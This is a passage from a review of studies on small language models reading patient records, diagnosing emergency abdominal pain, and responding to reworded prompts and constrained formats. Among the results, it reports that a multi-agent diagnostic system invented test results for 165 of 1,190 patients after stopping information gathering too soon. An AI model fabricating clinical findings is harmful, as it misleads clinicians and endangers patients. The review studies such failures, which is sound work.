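| Llama-Poro-2 8B | 70.2 (records that fit) | 74.5 | 0.9 |

Qwen3-4B is small enough to run on an ordinary desktop computer, yet its score fell by less than two points from the shortest quarter of records to the longest. Small size alone does not stop a model from using a record of 20,000 tokens. The quarters contain different patients, so the differences between them do not measure the effect of length alone, and the two smallest Google models scored higher on the longest records.

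In the Poro-2 results, only 955 of the 1,664 questions came with a record that fitted in the model's context window. On the longest quarter of records, both versions almost always failed, and the 70B version's extra parameters hardly helped. A program that counted how often each possible answer appeared in the record scored 45.4 percent overall. Any hospital system should therefore check first whether a record fits and warn the user if it does not.

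Models could still answer wrongly when the record fit in the context window. The hardest question was whether the patient had received treatment such as chemotherapy before surgery, which requires putting events in order. Llama 3.1 8B answered it correctly 10.7% of the time, MedGemma 4B 41.3%, Qwen3-4B 86.7% and Qwen3-30B-A3B 98.7%.

Even the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave 78 answers that the grading program marked wrong. The oncologist reviewed them and judged that 48 could have influenced a patient's care. That is 2.9 percent of all answers, or about one such error for every four patients.

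These records were also easier to use than full ones because the regional health authority had extracted only the information relevant to breast cancer before the researchers received them. The median record covered 14 years in just 1,792 words, so much had already been removed. The study is good evidence that small models can read a long selection of relevant text, but it doesn't show how well they perform when most of the text is irrelevant.

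The most useful result for a hospital with one graphics card may be from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. With its parameters rounded to 4 bits, it still answered 94.1 percent of the questions correctly and used at most 20.5 gigabytes of memory.

### Relevant notes and all the others

AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, addressed the problem of irrelevant text using 6,236 questions about patients in MIMIC, a public database of anonymised records from an American hospital. They knew which notes contained the answer to each question, so they could compare a model's answers when given only those notes with its answers when given all of the patient's notes.

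The four models were closely related. Qwen2.5 7B and 32B are general models, HuatuoGPT-o1 7B is a medical model built on Qwen2.5 7B, and QwQ 32B is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The most demanding question set, EHRNoteQA, has 962 questions that draw on about 2.3 discharge summaries per patient. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are for open-ended answers to the EHRNoteQA questions with records longer than 8,000 tokens. The retrieval tests, in which a search program chose what the model read, did not include QwQ.

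| Model | Relevant notes only | All notes | Retrieval, best of six settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 66.9 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.4 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.2 | 62.5 | 73.5 |

Adding the other notes lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score by more than five points and Qwen2.5 32B's by almost twelve. All of these records fit within the models' context windows, so the drop came from how the models used the text. HuatuoGPT-o1's score rose with the added notes, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from any single row.

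The effect of model size depended on how the team scored the answers. Given all notes from all records in the set, the 32B model chose the right option in 91.0 percent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 78.8 percent for the 7B model. On open-ended answers, the 7B model scored slightly higher for correctness, 70.5 against 67.9, but the larger model scored higher on a stricter comparison with the reference answers. The multiple-choice scores overstate the ability of all the models, since they picked the right option more than half the time with no notes at all. The correctness scores also have a weakness, because Qwen2.5 32B, one of the models in the test, assigned them.

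Reasoning helped on these questions. QwQ scored 75.5 for correctness with all notes, and its lead over Qwen2.5 32B was statistically significant. It had no lead on the stricter measures or on questions that needed only one note. AlMannaa and colleagues suggest that QwQ's answers included correct details missing from the reference. That would explain the pattern, but a clinician would have to read the answers to confirm it. The medically trained model did not measurably outperform its parent model.

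*ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test of clinical decisions in obstetrics and gynaecology, supports the same conclusion. Accuracy fell steadily across four groups of increasingly long records. The models' explanations also used less of the relevant evidence as the records grew, which suggests the models were overlooking it.

### Retrieval, splitting and summarising

If irrelevant text is the problem, one remedy is retrieval, in which a search program picks the passages that seem relevant to a question and gives the model only those. AlMannaa and colleagues split the notes into 512-token passages and ran two searches. The first looked for words shared with the question, and the second compared meanings, so that a search for "heart attack" could also find "myocardial infarction".

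They then combined the two rankings by giving each passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. A passage ranked first in one list and third in the other got 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032 points, while one ranked first in one list and missing from the other got about half that. Another model reordered the top passages by relevance, and the program put the final selection in date order. In some settings, the program supplied the whole note around each passage.

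The table above shows only the best of six retrieval settings, so it makes retrieval look better than it was. Four of the six gave Qwen2.5 7B a lower score than supplying all the notes. A hospital that installs a retrieval system without testing it on its own questions may well make the answers worse.

Retrieval can also hide changes over time. A search for "kidney function" may return only three of nine blood results, which may suggest a trend that is absent from the full set. AlMannaa and colleagues sorted 185 questions by type. On 41 questions about changes or the order of events, the whole record gave the better answer 22 times and retrieval 15 times. That difference could easily be chance, but the whole record also did better, 7 to 3, in a smaller set that they sorted by hand. On questions about discharge instructions, mental status and the overall clinical course, retrieval gave the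 better answer 29 times and the whole record 13 times.

Akinrele and colleagues compared retrieval with other methods on four models with 3B to 9B parameters, all run on one workstation. They used 100 invented patient histories, written as conversations and modelled on MIMIC records. The histories averaged 29.5 hospital admissions and about 35,000 tokens. Every method except supplying the whole history was limited to 7,000 tokens. Of the 1,000 questions, 286 had no answer in the history, and the model was supposed to point that out. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

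| What the model received | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history, as far as it fitted | 44.8 | 14.8 |
| Most recent admissions | 44.3 | 30.7 |
| Retrieved passages | 61.9 | 28.7 |
| Retrieved facts from summaries | 50.2 | 33.5 |
| Retrieved passages and facts | 63.1 | 30.9 |

The average in the first row is too low to be a fair argument for retrieval, because Mistral 7B produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when given the whole history. Of the other three models, Llama 3.2 3B and GLM-4 9B had context windows large enough for every history, and they gained only about two points each when passages and facts replaced the history. Qwen3-8B gained nine points, but its window of 32,000 tokens was too small for more than half of the histories. Retrieval therefore mainly helped models that could not fit the whole record. Llama and GLM-4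 still did slightly better with a fifth of the text, which also saves memory and time.

The simplest remedy is to supply only the latest notes, but this would miss older information, such as an allergy recorded ten years ago. Qwen3-8B answered 83.8 percent of questions correctly when the evidence was at most two admissions from the end of the history, but 36.1 percent when it was more than twenty admissions back.

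Summarising shortens the record before anyone asks a question. Akinrele and colleagues had a 4B model extract up to ten facts from each admission and searched those facts instead of the original text. This approach scored almost twelve points lower on answerable questions than retrieving the original passages. The facts are selected before it is known which ones will matter. If the summary leaves out why a doctor paused a patient's warfarin, the model that answers the question cannot recover the reason. Supplying the original passages alongside the facts eliminated the loss.

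None of the remedies got the models to report reliably that an answer was missing. Even with the best method, they accepted a false premise about two thirds of the time. Qwen3-8B almost never flagged one when the question compared several admissions. Another language model graded the answers, and its verdicts matched a second grader model's in 79 percent of cases, so small differences between methods are unreliable, but a failure rate of two thirds is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

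The remaining remedy is to split the record, have the model read each part separately, and combine the results. This works when each part can be judged alone, such as when looking for any mention of a penicillin allergy, but works badly when the answer depends on comparing the parts. *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records* (Kaul, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems that divide tasks this way on questions about groups of patients. Two of them often did worse than a single model that received everything at once.

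### Training a model to read further

Developers can also try to train the model to use long texts better. Yang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Fine-tuning medical language models for enhanced long-contextual understanding and domain expertise* (2025) that medical training damages this ability and that general training can restore it. They tested models on Chinese medical questions, supplying the textbook statements that contained the answers. The best of six medical models scored 34.7 percent, less than the weakest of five general models. The team then trained the medical models further on general questions and answers. Four improved, with HuatuoGPT-II rising from 4.7 to 18.2 percent and IvyGPT from 32.3 to 40.5. One hardly changed, and another lost almost five points.

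The gains in this experiment probably reflect better instruction following. Yang and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model added an explanation, and HuatuoGPT-II often discussed the options instead of just naming a letter. The experiment does not show that the models got better at reading long texts, since the sample prompt in the paper is only a few hundred words long and even BioMistral could have processed all of it. Better instruction following is still useful, and another experiment in the paper supports mixing general examples into medical training. Qwen1.5 7B scored 63.0 percent when nine tenths of its training examples were general and 59.7 percent when nine tenths were medical.

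*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) provides better evidence on length, though for a general model. The developers hid a sentence in long texts, much as the Lausanne team did, and the 7B model could find it in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. They then instruction-tuned several versions on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Two could still find the sentence in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, but a third, which had about four times as much tuning data as one of the others, was reliable only up to 22,000.

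Extensive training on short texts can apparently reduce how much text a model handles well, even if its advertised window stays the same. This makes it more plausible that Meditron3-Phi4 failed because its training cut outputs off at 1,000 tokens, which is the Lausanne team's explanation. The Lucie developers recommend including longer examples but left that for later work. For a medical model, the natural long examples would be patient records, which hospitals can rarely share.

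### Records that are still too long

Small models now have context windows large enough for a single letter or the notes from one admission in English. Twenty letters come to 80,000 tokens, which fit into a window of 128,000 but not one of 32,000. A few patients' records exceed even the larger window, including one of 131,000 tokens in AlMannaa and colleagues' collection. Records that long require retrieval, despite its faults.

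Patient records use more tokens in Finnish than in English because language models split Finnish words into many more pieces. The median Finnish record had 1,792 words but about 8,200 tokens, or more than four tokens per word, compared with about one and a third in English. At that rate, twenty Finnish letters of 3,000 words each would come to roughly 270,000 tokens, about twice what a 128,000-token window can hold. Hospitals that work in languages other than English should count tokens in their own records before relying on English figures.

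Coded data also take up a lot of space. Kaul and colleagues found that a typical medical code, written out with its description, uses 8 to 20 tokens. A patient with 5,000 coded events would therefore need 40,000 to 100,000 tokens for the codes alone. The codes could be written more briefly, but general prompt-compression methods made the answers worse in their tests.

Small models still cannot handle questions about many patients at once. Kaul and colleagues, for example, asked models whether a group of emergency patients included a cluster with an unusual combination of symptoms. The records for groups of 10 to 50 invented patients typically took up 64,000 to 256,000 tokens. Even the largest commercial models became less accurate as the input grew longer, and medical training made little difference. If a hospital can state exactly what it is looking for, an ordinary database query will search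 all its coded records without needing a context window.

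## Diagnosing 2,400 emergency patients with open models

AlMannaa and colleagues found that extra notes could lower a model's accuracy even when the whole record fitted into its context window. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, had already seen something similar in a more realistic test, in which models had to work out why patients had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain. All five models had 70 billion parameters, far more than a small model, but they still struggled to follow instructions and to use the information they had, two faults that people often blame on small size. The models date from 2023 and their scores are out of date, but later studies of the same patients show which of these faults have lasted.

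### The task

The 2,400 patients came from MIMIC, the American hospital database. Among them, 957 had appendicitis, 648 cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 pancreatitis and 257 diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the bowel). The team left out patients whose history already named the disease, cut the radiologists' conclusions from the imaging reports and blanked out any remaining mention of the diagnosis. They called the dataset MIMIC-CDM, for clinical decision making.

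A model starts with only the history of the present illness. It writes out its reasoning, then uses a fixed format to request a physical examination, laboratory tests or imaging. A program looks up the result in the patient's record and returns it, or reports that it is unavailable. This continues until the model gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The instructions do not list the four diseases. In a second version of the task, the model receives the history, the examination, the relevant laboratory results and all abdominal imaging reports at once, and only has to make the diagnosis.

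MIMIC's terms of use prohibit sending the data to outside companies, so the team tested open-weight models, all derived from Llama 2. Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM were general models, and Clinical Camel and Meditron were medical ones. With the parameters rounded to 4 bits, each took up about 40 gigabytes and ran on a single graphics card.

### Two medical models that could not take part

Clinical Camel and Meditron produced repetitive nonsense on the interactive task. Hager and colleagues attribute this to a lack of instruction tuning. They dropped both models from every test except the version that supplied all the information.

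In that version, the team compared the models with four doctors on 80 patients, 20 with each disease. The doctors also diagnosed 20 patients with other conditions, such as a hernia, so they wouldn't notice that the same four diseases kept coming up. Three German doctors in training averaged 87.5 percent, and an American with 29 years of experience scored 92.5 percent. The models averaged 16 to 25 points lower than the doctors.

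Neither medical model was significantly better than the general models as a group. Clinical Camel did beat Llama 2 Chat, and across all 2,400 patients it averaged 73 percent, against 68 percent for OASST, the best general model. Medical training may therefore have helped, but the models also differed in their instruction tuning, so Clinical Camel's lead can't be attributed to medical training alone.

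Meditron did at least as well as the other models on three of the diseases but failed on the fourth, cholecystitis. It diagnosed most patients who had cholecystitis with "gallstones" and did not mention inflammation. This omission is serious because many people have gallstones that need no treatment, while an inflamed gallbladder is usually treated with antibiotics and surgery.

### Diagnosing too early

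The three remaining models did worse when they had to gather the information themselves. The accuracies below are averages that give each disease equal weight.

| Model (70B) | Everything supplied (%) | Model requests information (%) | Patients for whom it requested a physical examination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8 | 45.5 | 98.1 |
| OASST | 67.8 | 54.9 | 87.7 |
| WizardLM | 65.1 | 53.9 | 63.9 |

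Appendicitis was the easiest disease to diagnose, with accuracies of 74.6 to 82.0 percent in the interactive task. In 83 percent of patients with appendicitis, the radiologist's report directly described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid.

Part of the drop occurred because the models did not request needed tests. Among patients with pancreatitis, OASST requested pancreatic enzymes, the key blood test for the disease, for only 56.5 percent and correctly diagnosed 44.1 percent. The models also often gave a diagnosis without any abdominal imaging. No doctor attempted the interactive task, so there is no human score for comparison, but the doctors who had treated these patients had ordered every required category of test.

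The models also misread results they did have. The team gave them each laboratory value with its normal range and asked whether it was below, within or above that range. OASST recognised 77.2 percent of the high values and WizardLM only 24.1 percent. Hospitals should make this comparison with a line of ordinary code, which would get every value right.

The models often failed to follow instructions, making an error in requesting the next step once every two to four patients and calling a nonexistent tool once every two to five. The program tolerated some formatting errors, so a model that wrote "perform a physical examination" in the wrong place still received the findings. Small formatting errors therefore don't explain the low accuracies. Accuracy would probably be lower in a hospital system that accepted only correctly formatted requests.

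### More information and lower accuracy

Hager and colleagues also gave the models the patient's history and the results of only one kind of examination. For pancreatitis, providing only laboratory results instead of all the examination results raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, OASST's by 9.5 and WizardLM's by 8.6. For cholecystitis, providing only the radiologists' reports raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy by 18.5 points and WizardLM's by 16.5.

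Lack of space does not explain this, because the relevant information averaged 2,080 tokens per patient, about half of what these models could take in. The decisive result was in the prompt, but the models made less use of it when other results surrounded it. The same models could still do better with everything supplied than when they chose the tests themselves, because a pancreatic enzyme result among many others is more useful than one the model never requested.

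A doctor could not achieve these gains, however, because the best examination to give the model depends on the disease, which the doctor does not yet know. The gains may also overstate the improvement, because the study measured the share of patients with each disease whom a model diagnosed correctly. A model given only blood tests may diagnose pancreatitis more often in all patients, which would raise its score on pancreatitis and lower its scores on the other diseases.

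The order of the information also affected the models' accuracy. The team kept the history first and tried all six orders of the examination, laboratory results and imaging. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 points between the best and worst order. The largest ranges for OASST and WizardLM, both on cholecystitis, were 7.9 and 5.4 points. No order was best for every disease, so a hospital could not solve the problem by always using the same one. Small changes to the wording of the instructions also changed the results.

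### Summarising and removing normal results

The team tried two remedies that required no training. In the first, when a conversation approached the context limit, the model replaced each result it had received with a summary, leaving the history and instructions unchanged. Without this step, average accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, though accuracy on diverticulitis fell by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Summarising helped, but it did little to close the gap of 16 points or more between the models and the doctors.

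The second remedy was to remove every normal laboratory result from the list before giving it to the model. This generally improved accuracy when the models received everything at once, as one would expect of models that could not reliably tell normal values from abnormal ones. But it also removes useful evidence. A normal level of pancreatic enzymes is a good reason to doubt pancreatitis, and a model given only abnormal values can't tell whether the enzymes were normal or never measured.

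### Newer general models

General models have since become much better at diagnosing these patients. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi et al., 2025) tested eight of them on an adapted version of the interactive task. With each disease weighted equally, Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.5 percent on the half of the patients reserved for testing, almost 16 points more than OASST, a model of the same size. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein et al., 2026) used the original scoring rules but also let the models question a simulated patient. Two large open-weight models, Qwen-3.5 and GLM-4.5-Air, reached 83.8 and 81.2 percent.

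Zhang and colleagues report, only for comparison, that the best earlier result for an open-weight model on the dataset's public leaderboard was 70.5 percent, by Gemma 3. This is the most useful figure for a hospital with modest hardware, because the largest version of Gemma 3 has 27B parameters. A small general model had therefore beaten the 70B models of 2024 by a wide margin without any medical training.

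Diagnosing too early remained a problem in 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the eight models in the study by Bedi and colleagues, requested only about three tests per hundred patients. It still scored 58.8 percent, more than OASST had managed with test results, so the patient history alone is quite informative. When the team ran three copies of o3-mini and assigned one only to gather information, the score rose to 73.7 percent. The model could evidently use test results but rarely requested them. A hospital can fix this by requiring certain tests before the model answers.

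Models had become better at reading laboratory values but still did so unreliably. The best of the eight classified 85.4 percent of values correctly and the worst 71.9 percent. Combining models also created a new danger. A system that used the best model for each step invented test results for 165 of 1,190 patients, mostly after the model gathering information had stopped too soon.

### Small models trained on the task

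In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on part of the dataset. The model learned partly from the correct diagnoses and partly by trial and error. It gained points for a correct final diagnosis and lost points for a wrong one or a badly formatted answer. It also lost points for each test, in proportion to the test's price. Average accuracy rose from 64.5 to 81.3 percent, while the average cost of the tests fell from $1,522 to $1,296 per patient. A standard prompting method with no training reached 74.9 percent accuracy.

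These scores are not directly comparable with the 2024 ones because the prompt listed the four diseases and the available tests. Choosing among four diseases is much easier than naming one unaided. Still, a 7B general model could evidently handle the interactive format, and training on local cases made it more accurate and more economical.

The same study weakens the claim that more information does harm. When the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to diagnose from the complete record, the model scored 92.8 percent, 11.5 points more than the version that chose its own tests. Some of the distraction seen in 2024 probably occurred because the models had not been trained on this kind of record. However, the tests for the complete record cost $3,793 per patient, and real patients have to wait for each result.

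Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, taught Llama 3 8B which test to request next without anyone having to label the right choice. One model estimates the probability of the true disease before and after each possible test, and the value of the test is

log(probability after) − log(probability before).

Suppose the probability of appendicitis is 0.30, and a scan would raise it to 0.90 and a blood test to 0.45. Each test's value is the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, which is about 1.10 for the scan and 0.41 for the blood test. In the simplest setting, a second model learns to choose the scan twice as often as the blood test. Shen and colleagues report higher accuracy than comparable step-by-step methods, with fewer tests.

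### Learning from earlier cases

DxEvolve, the system described in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), leaves the underlying models' parameters unchanged. After each practice case, it writes a short note on what to look for and which tests helped, and it can search these notes when diagnosing a new patient. With the best underlying model, DxEvolve scored 90.4 percent on the 80 patients whom the four doctors had diagnosed, while the doctors scored 88.8 percent.

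That lead amounts to about one patient. DxEvolve had to request its information while the doctors received everything, which makes its result more impressive. But unlike the doctors, it had practised on the rest of the dataset, where every patient had one of the same four diseases. Most of its gain came from the notes. Its accuracy rose by an average of 11.2 percent over the original method, and by 9.1 percent over the same system without the notes.

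The table brings together the interactive results. Differences of a few points mean little because the conditions and the ways of averaging vary.

| Model | Conditions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OASST 70B | Original task, 2024 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 3 (27B at most) | Public leaderboard | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adapted task, half of the patients | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Diseases and tests listed, no training | 74.9 |
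| Qwen2.5 7B | Diseases and tests listed, trained on the task | 81.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Simulated patient to question | 81.2 |
| Qwen-3.5 | Simulated patient to question | 83.8 |
| DxEvolve, best model | Notes from earlier cases, 80 patients | 90.4 |

### Medical models still left out

All the small models in the table are general-purpose. Ren and colleagues tested Clinical Camel and Google's much newer MedGemma only with full information, because neither could keep to the interactive format. The 2024 finding about medical models has therefore held up better than the scores. Missing instruction tuning alone can't explain it, since MedGemma comes in instruction-tuned versions. Apparently, a model that can answer medical questions can't necessarily request tests in a fixed format over several turns.

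General models can fail in this way too. Zhang and colleagues rejected several candidates before their main experiments, some because they made malformed requests. They did use MedGemma as a critic that the main model could consult before making a diagnosis. On a related set of patients with seven diseases, accuracy was 87.1 percent with the critic and 88.4 percent without it.

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model assign a probability to every available option instead of writing requests, and a simple program then carried out the most probable one. This rules out malformed requests, so it might suit a medical model that knows the diseases but handles instructions badly. The system was right on 86.5 percent of 546 admissions for twelve diseases at the same Boston hospital. In most of its errors on cholecystitis, it identified the gallstones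 but missed the inflammation, as Meditron had in 2024.

The system was also much more consistent than the models of 2024. Its accuracy changed by −2.1 to +1.3 points across 14 variants with reordered options, reworded questions or a different record format. However, reordering options is a milder test than reordering the evidence, and rewording can affect a model that writes its own answers in more ways than one that chooses from a list.

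## One clinical question asked in five wordings

Hager and colleagues found that small changes to the instructions could change the diagnoses that 70B models gave. Hariprasad tested five models of 2B to 7B for the same weakness and also counted how often they failed to answer in the requested format. All five ran on an ordinary computer without a graphics card. Four were general models with instruction tuning. The fifth, Meditron-7B, had medical pretraining but no instruction tuning.

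Hariprasad took 200 questions each from MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance examinations. Each of the five models received every question in five wordings: a standard request, a formal one, one in plain language, one that told the model it was a physician sitting a licensing examination, and a very short one. This produced 15,000 answers. Only the request around the medical question and its options changed. The models always picked the most probable next token, so any difference between a model's answers to the same question came from the wording.

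### Measuring consistency and unusable answers

The consistency score for a question is the share of the five wordings that produced the most common answer:

consistency = (wordings that gave the most common answer) / 5.

Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8B model from Microsoft, answered five wordings of a MedQA question about where the blood contains the least oxygen both before and after exercise. It correctly chose the coronary sinus for three wordings and chose the inferior vena cava for the other two, so its consistency was 3/5, or 0.60. Accuracy is based on the most common answer, so this question counted as correct.

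The rate of unusable answers is the share of all answers in which a program found no valid option. The program looked for the first letter from A to D that stood alone, or the first "yes", "no" or "maybe". Hariprasad capped every answer at 10 tokens, so a model that began with a long introductory phrase could run out of tokens before it reached the letter.

| Model | MedQA consistency | MedQA accuracy (%) | MedQA unusable (%) | PubMedQA consistency | PubMedQA accuracy (%) | PubMedQA unusable (%) |
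|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.888 | 40.0 | 2.1 | 0.845 | 33.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.776 | 49.0 | 0.8 | 0.807 | 65.0 | 2.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 0.698 | 48.0 | 10.5 | 0.830 | 48.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.800 | 45.0 | 4.7 | 0.825 | 42.5 | 7.2 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.761 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 0.010 | 2.0 | 99.0 |

Size did not predict reliability within this narrow range. Llama 3.2 3B was more accurate than Mistral 7B on all three question sets and gave fewer unusable answers on each.

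Unusable answers evidently lowered the consistency score too. The formula's minimum score is 0.2, but Meditron-7B scored 0.010 on PubMedQA, which is exactly the share of its runs that gave usable answers (10 of 1,000). Some of Phi-3 Mini's apparent inconsistency on MedQA may therefore be a formatting problem.

### The same wrong answer five times

Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on every question set and the least accurate of the four instruction-tuned models. On 77 of the 200 MedQA questions, it gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings. One of these questions describes a 38-year-old woman with chest pain that wakes her at night, a typical sign of spasm in the heart's arteries. The right treatment was a nitrate. Each time, Gemma 2 chose propranolol, a drug that can make such spasms worse.

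Rewording a question to see whether the answer stayed the same would not have helped a doctor judge whether Gemma 2 was right. It gave the same answer to all five wordings of 127 MedQA questions, but only 50 of those answers, or 39 percent, were right. On the other 73 questions, its most common answer was right 41 percent of the time.

Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 picked up fixed ways of answering from the larger model whose outputs it was trained to imitate. That may be part of the reason, but Llama 3.2 also learned from larger models and did not show the same pattern.

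### Asking the model to play a physician

Phi-3 Mini answered 48.0 percent of MedQA questions correctly with the shortest wording and 26.5 percent when told it was a physician. But the results as a whole don't support Hariprasad's general conclusion that developers of healthcare tools should avoid such roleplay. Among the four instruction-tuned models, the physician wording was the worst of the five in seven of twelve comparisons and tied for worst in one. Llama 3.2 had its best PubMedQA score, 65.0 percent, with the physician wording.

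The 10-token cap may explain much of Phi-3 Mini's loss. In the published example, the model answered the physician wording with a full sentence beginning "The correct answer is" and the shortest wording with a single letter. Phi-3 Mini gave about 105 unusable answers on MedQA, and Hariprasad notes that its failures seemed to depend on the wording. If most of them came from the physician wording, they would make up as much as half of the 200 answers to that wording. On PubMedQA, where Phi-3 Mini gave no unusable answers, it scored 47.5 percent with the physician wording and 31.0 percent with the shortest. The formal wording also began by calling the model a medical expert, and it did little harm on MedQA.

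*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of roleplay because it changed one sentence of the prompt and kept everything else fixed. Five medical models of 7B to 72B parameters had to decide whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency department. Telling the models that they were emergency staff raised accuracy by about 20 points on patients with a suspected stroke and lowered it by about 10 on routine cases. The role may simply have made the models more likely to recommend emergency care. A hospital should test a role on the kinds of patients it sees before adding that role to a prompt.

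### Why Meditron-7B gave almost no answers

Meditron-7B's 99.0 percent rate of unusable answers is the most striking result in Hariprasad's study, but it is weak evidence about small models. The model had no instruction tuning, so it would naturally follow a research abstract and a question with more text, which the cap cut off after 10 tokens. The rate was lower on MedQA, at 22.8 percent, probably because the lettered options made a letter a more likely continuation.

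*MEDITRON-70B* (2023), the developers' own paper, reports results for the same model under other conditions. With three worked examples in the prompt, Meditron-7B answered an average of 69.3 percent of PubMedQA questions correctly, but its score varied widely across three random choices of examples, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points. After fine-tuning on PubMedQA questions, it scored 74.4 percent. The model had 7 billion parameters throughout, so the failure comes from a missing training step and the way Hariprasad asked the questions. The missing step also kept Meditron 70B, which has ten times as many parameters, from taking part in the interactive emergency task.

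Hariprasad also concludes that medical knowledge and the ability to follow instructions are separate. That is probably true, but these results alone can't show it, because Meditron-7B scored 26.5 to 30.5 percent on MedQA in four of the wordings, and guessing among four options would give 25. *MEDITRON-70B* reports that the 7B model scored 52.0 percent on four-option MedQA questions after fine-tuning, which is better evidence of its medical knowledge.

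### Permitting only valid answers

Constrained decoding prevents unusable answers without any further training. Before the model picks a token, a program sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero. It then divides each remaining probability by their sum:

new probability = old probability / (sum of the old probabilities of all permitted tokens).

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.05, "no" 0.03 and "maybe" 0.02, and the other 0.90 goes to words that would start some other sentence. The program permits only the three answers, so it divides their probabilities by their total, 0.10, to get 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the model answers "yes". For a longer output, such as a form with fields for drug and dose, the program repeats this for every token.

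Constrained decoding guarantees the form of an answer but not its content. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested it on five general-purpose models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 14 non-medical tasks. Between 78.6 and 100 percent of outputs had a valid form without constraints, and all did with them. The faster of two programs for applying the constraints slowed most of the models by less than 4 percent. Constraints also corrected some content. For example, a model that had written a price as text now had to write a number.

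The constraints did not ensure that a model did everything it was asked. Chavan told Qwen3-0.6B to search the web and send an email, but it only searched, with or without constraints. This output was valid because the format required at least one action. Llama 3.2 1B included the email under one of the programs, but the message consisted of the numbers 1 to 5.

Forcing a model to follow an output format can even make its answers worse. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared requesting a format in writing with forcing it, in three models of 0.5B to 1.7B parameters. Forcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 percent but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. The practical loss was smaller, because software could not use many of the correct answers produced by the written request. Only 12.0 percent of the outputs from that request were both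 correct and usable.

In a second, more worrying experiment, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned requests for meetings into calendar entries. Every entry was valid even without constraints, but forcing the format cut the share of correct entries from 91.5 to 48.0 percent. Almost all the errors were in the length of the meeting, which in one case was entered as 180 minutes instead of the 30 requested. The same kind of error in a prescription would be a wrong dose in the correct field, which no format check would catch.

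Ray recommends letting the model work out its answer freely and imposing the format afterwards. This is sensible, but the calendar experiment hardly tested it, because a program repackaged entries the model had already written correctly. Before forcing a format, a hospital should compare the content of the answers with and without it.

### Rewording the patient's case

Hariprasad changed only the request. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) kept the request fixed and had a language model reword each medical case in ten ways. They used 100 questions from MedQA and 100 from DiagnosisQA, another set of medical questions. Some versions expanded abbreviations, for example, and others replaced clinical terms with everyday ones.

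A rewording is a fair test only if it keeps the original meaning. Changing "denies chest pain" to "has chest pain", for example, would reverse it. The team therefore checked the rewordings with three models trained to classify whether one statement implies another. A rewording passed only if at least two of the models classified it and the original as implying each other. Two other language models and a clinician then reviewed the results, which left 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings.

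Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, nine of them medical. They took the most probable letter from A to E as each model's answer, so every answer was usable. Even so, 7 to 17 percent of the rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and the question set. For 15 to 37 percent of the questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Constraining the output format therefore does not remove sensitivity to wording.

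Medical models were not consistently more or less stable than general ones. The team made 14 comparisons between a medical model and a general model of the same family and size. Only one difference in the share of changed answers was statistically significant, and in that comparison the medical model was less stable. That result could be due to chance, since 14 comparisons would produce at least one significant difference about half the time even if the models were equally stable. With 100 questions in each set, the study could also have missed moderate differences.

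Several of the most stable models were among the larger ones. Rewording a question changed the answer only 7 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA and for Qwen2.5 7B on MedQA. But Qwen2.5 1.5B switched least often between right and wrong answers on MedQA, and it got only 29 percent of the original questions right. A model that is wrong in every wording counts as stable, as Gemma 2 did in Hariprasad's study, so stability scores are of little use without accuracy scores.

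Rephrasing the question at the end of a case and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones changed the answers most, while expanding abbreviations generally had little effect. A tool that works for doctors may therefore be less reliable when patients describe their own symptoms. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Mistral 7B gave its chosen MedQA answers an average probability of 91 percent but was right 38 percent of the time.

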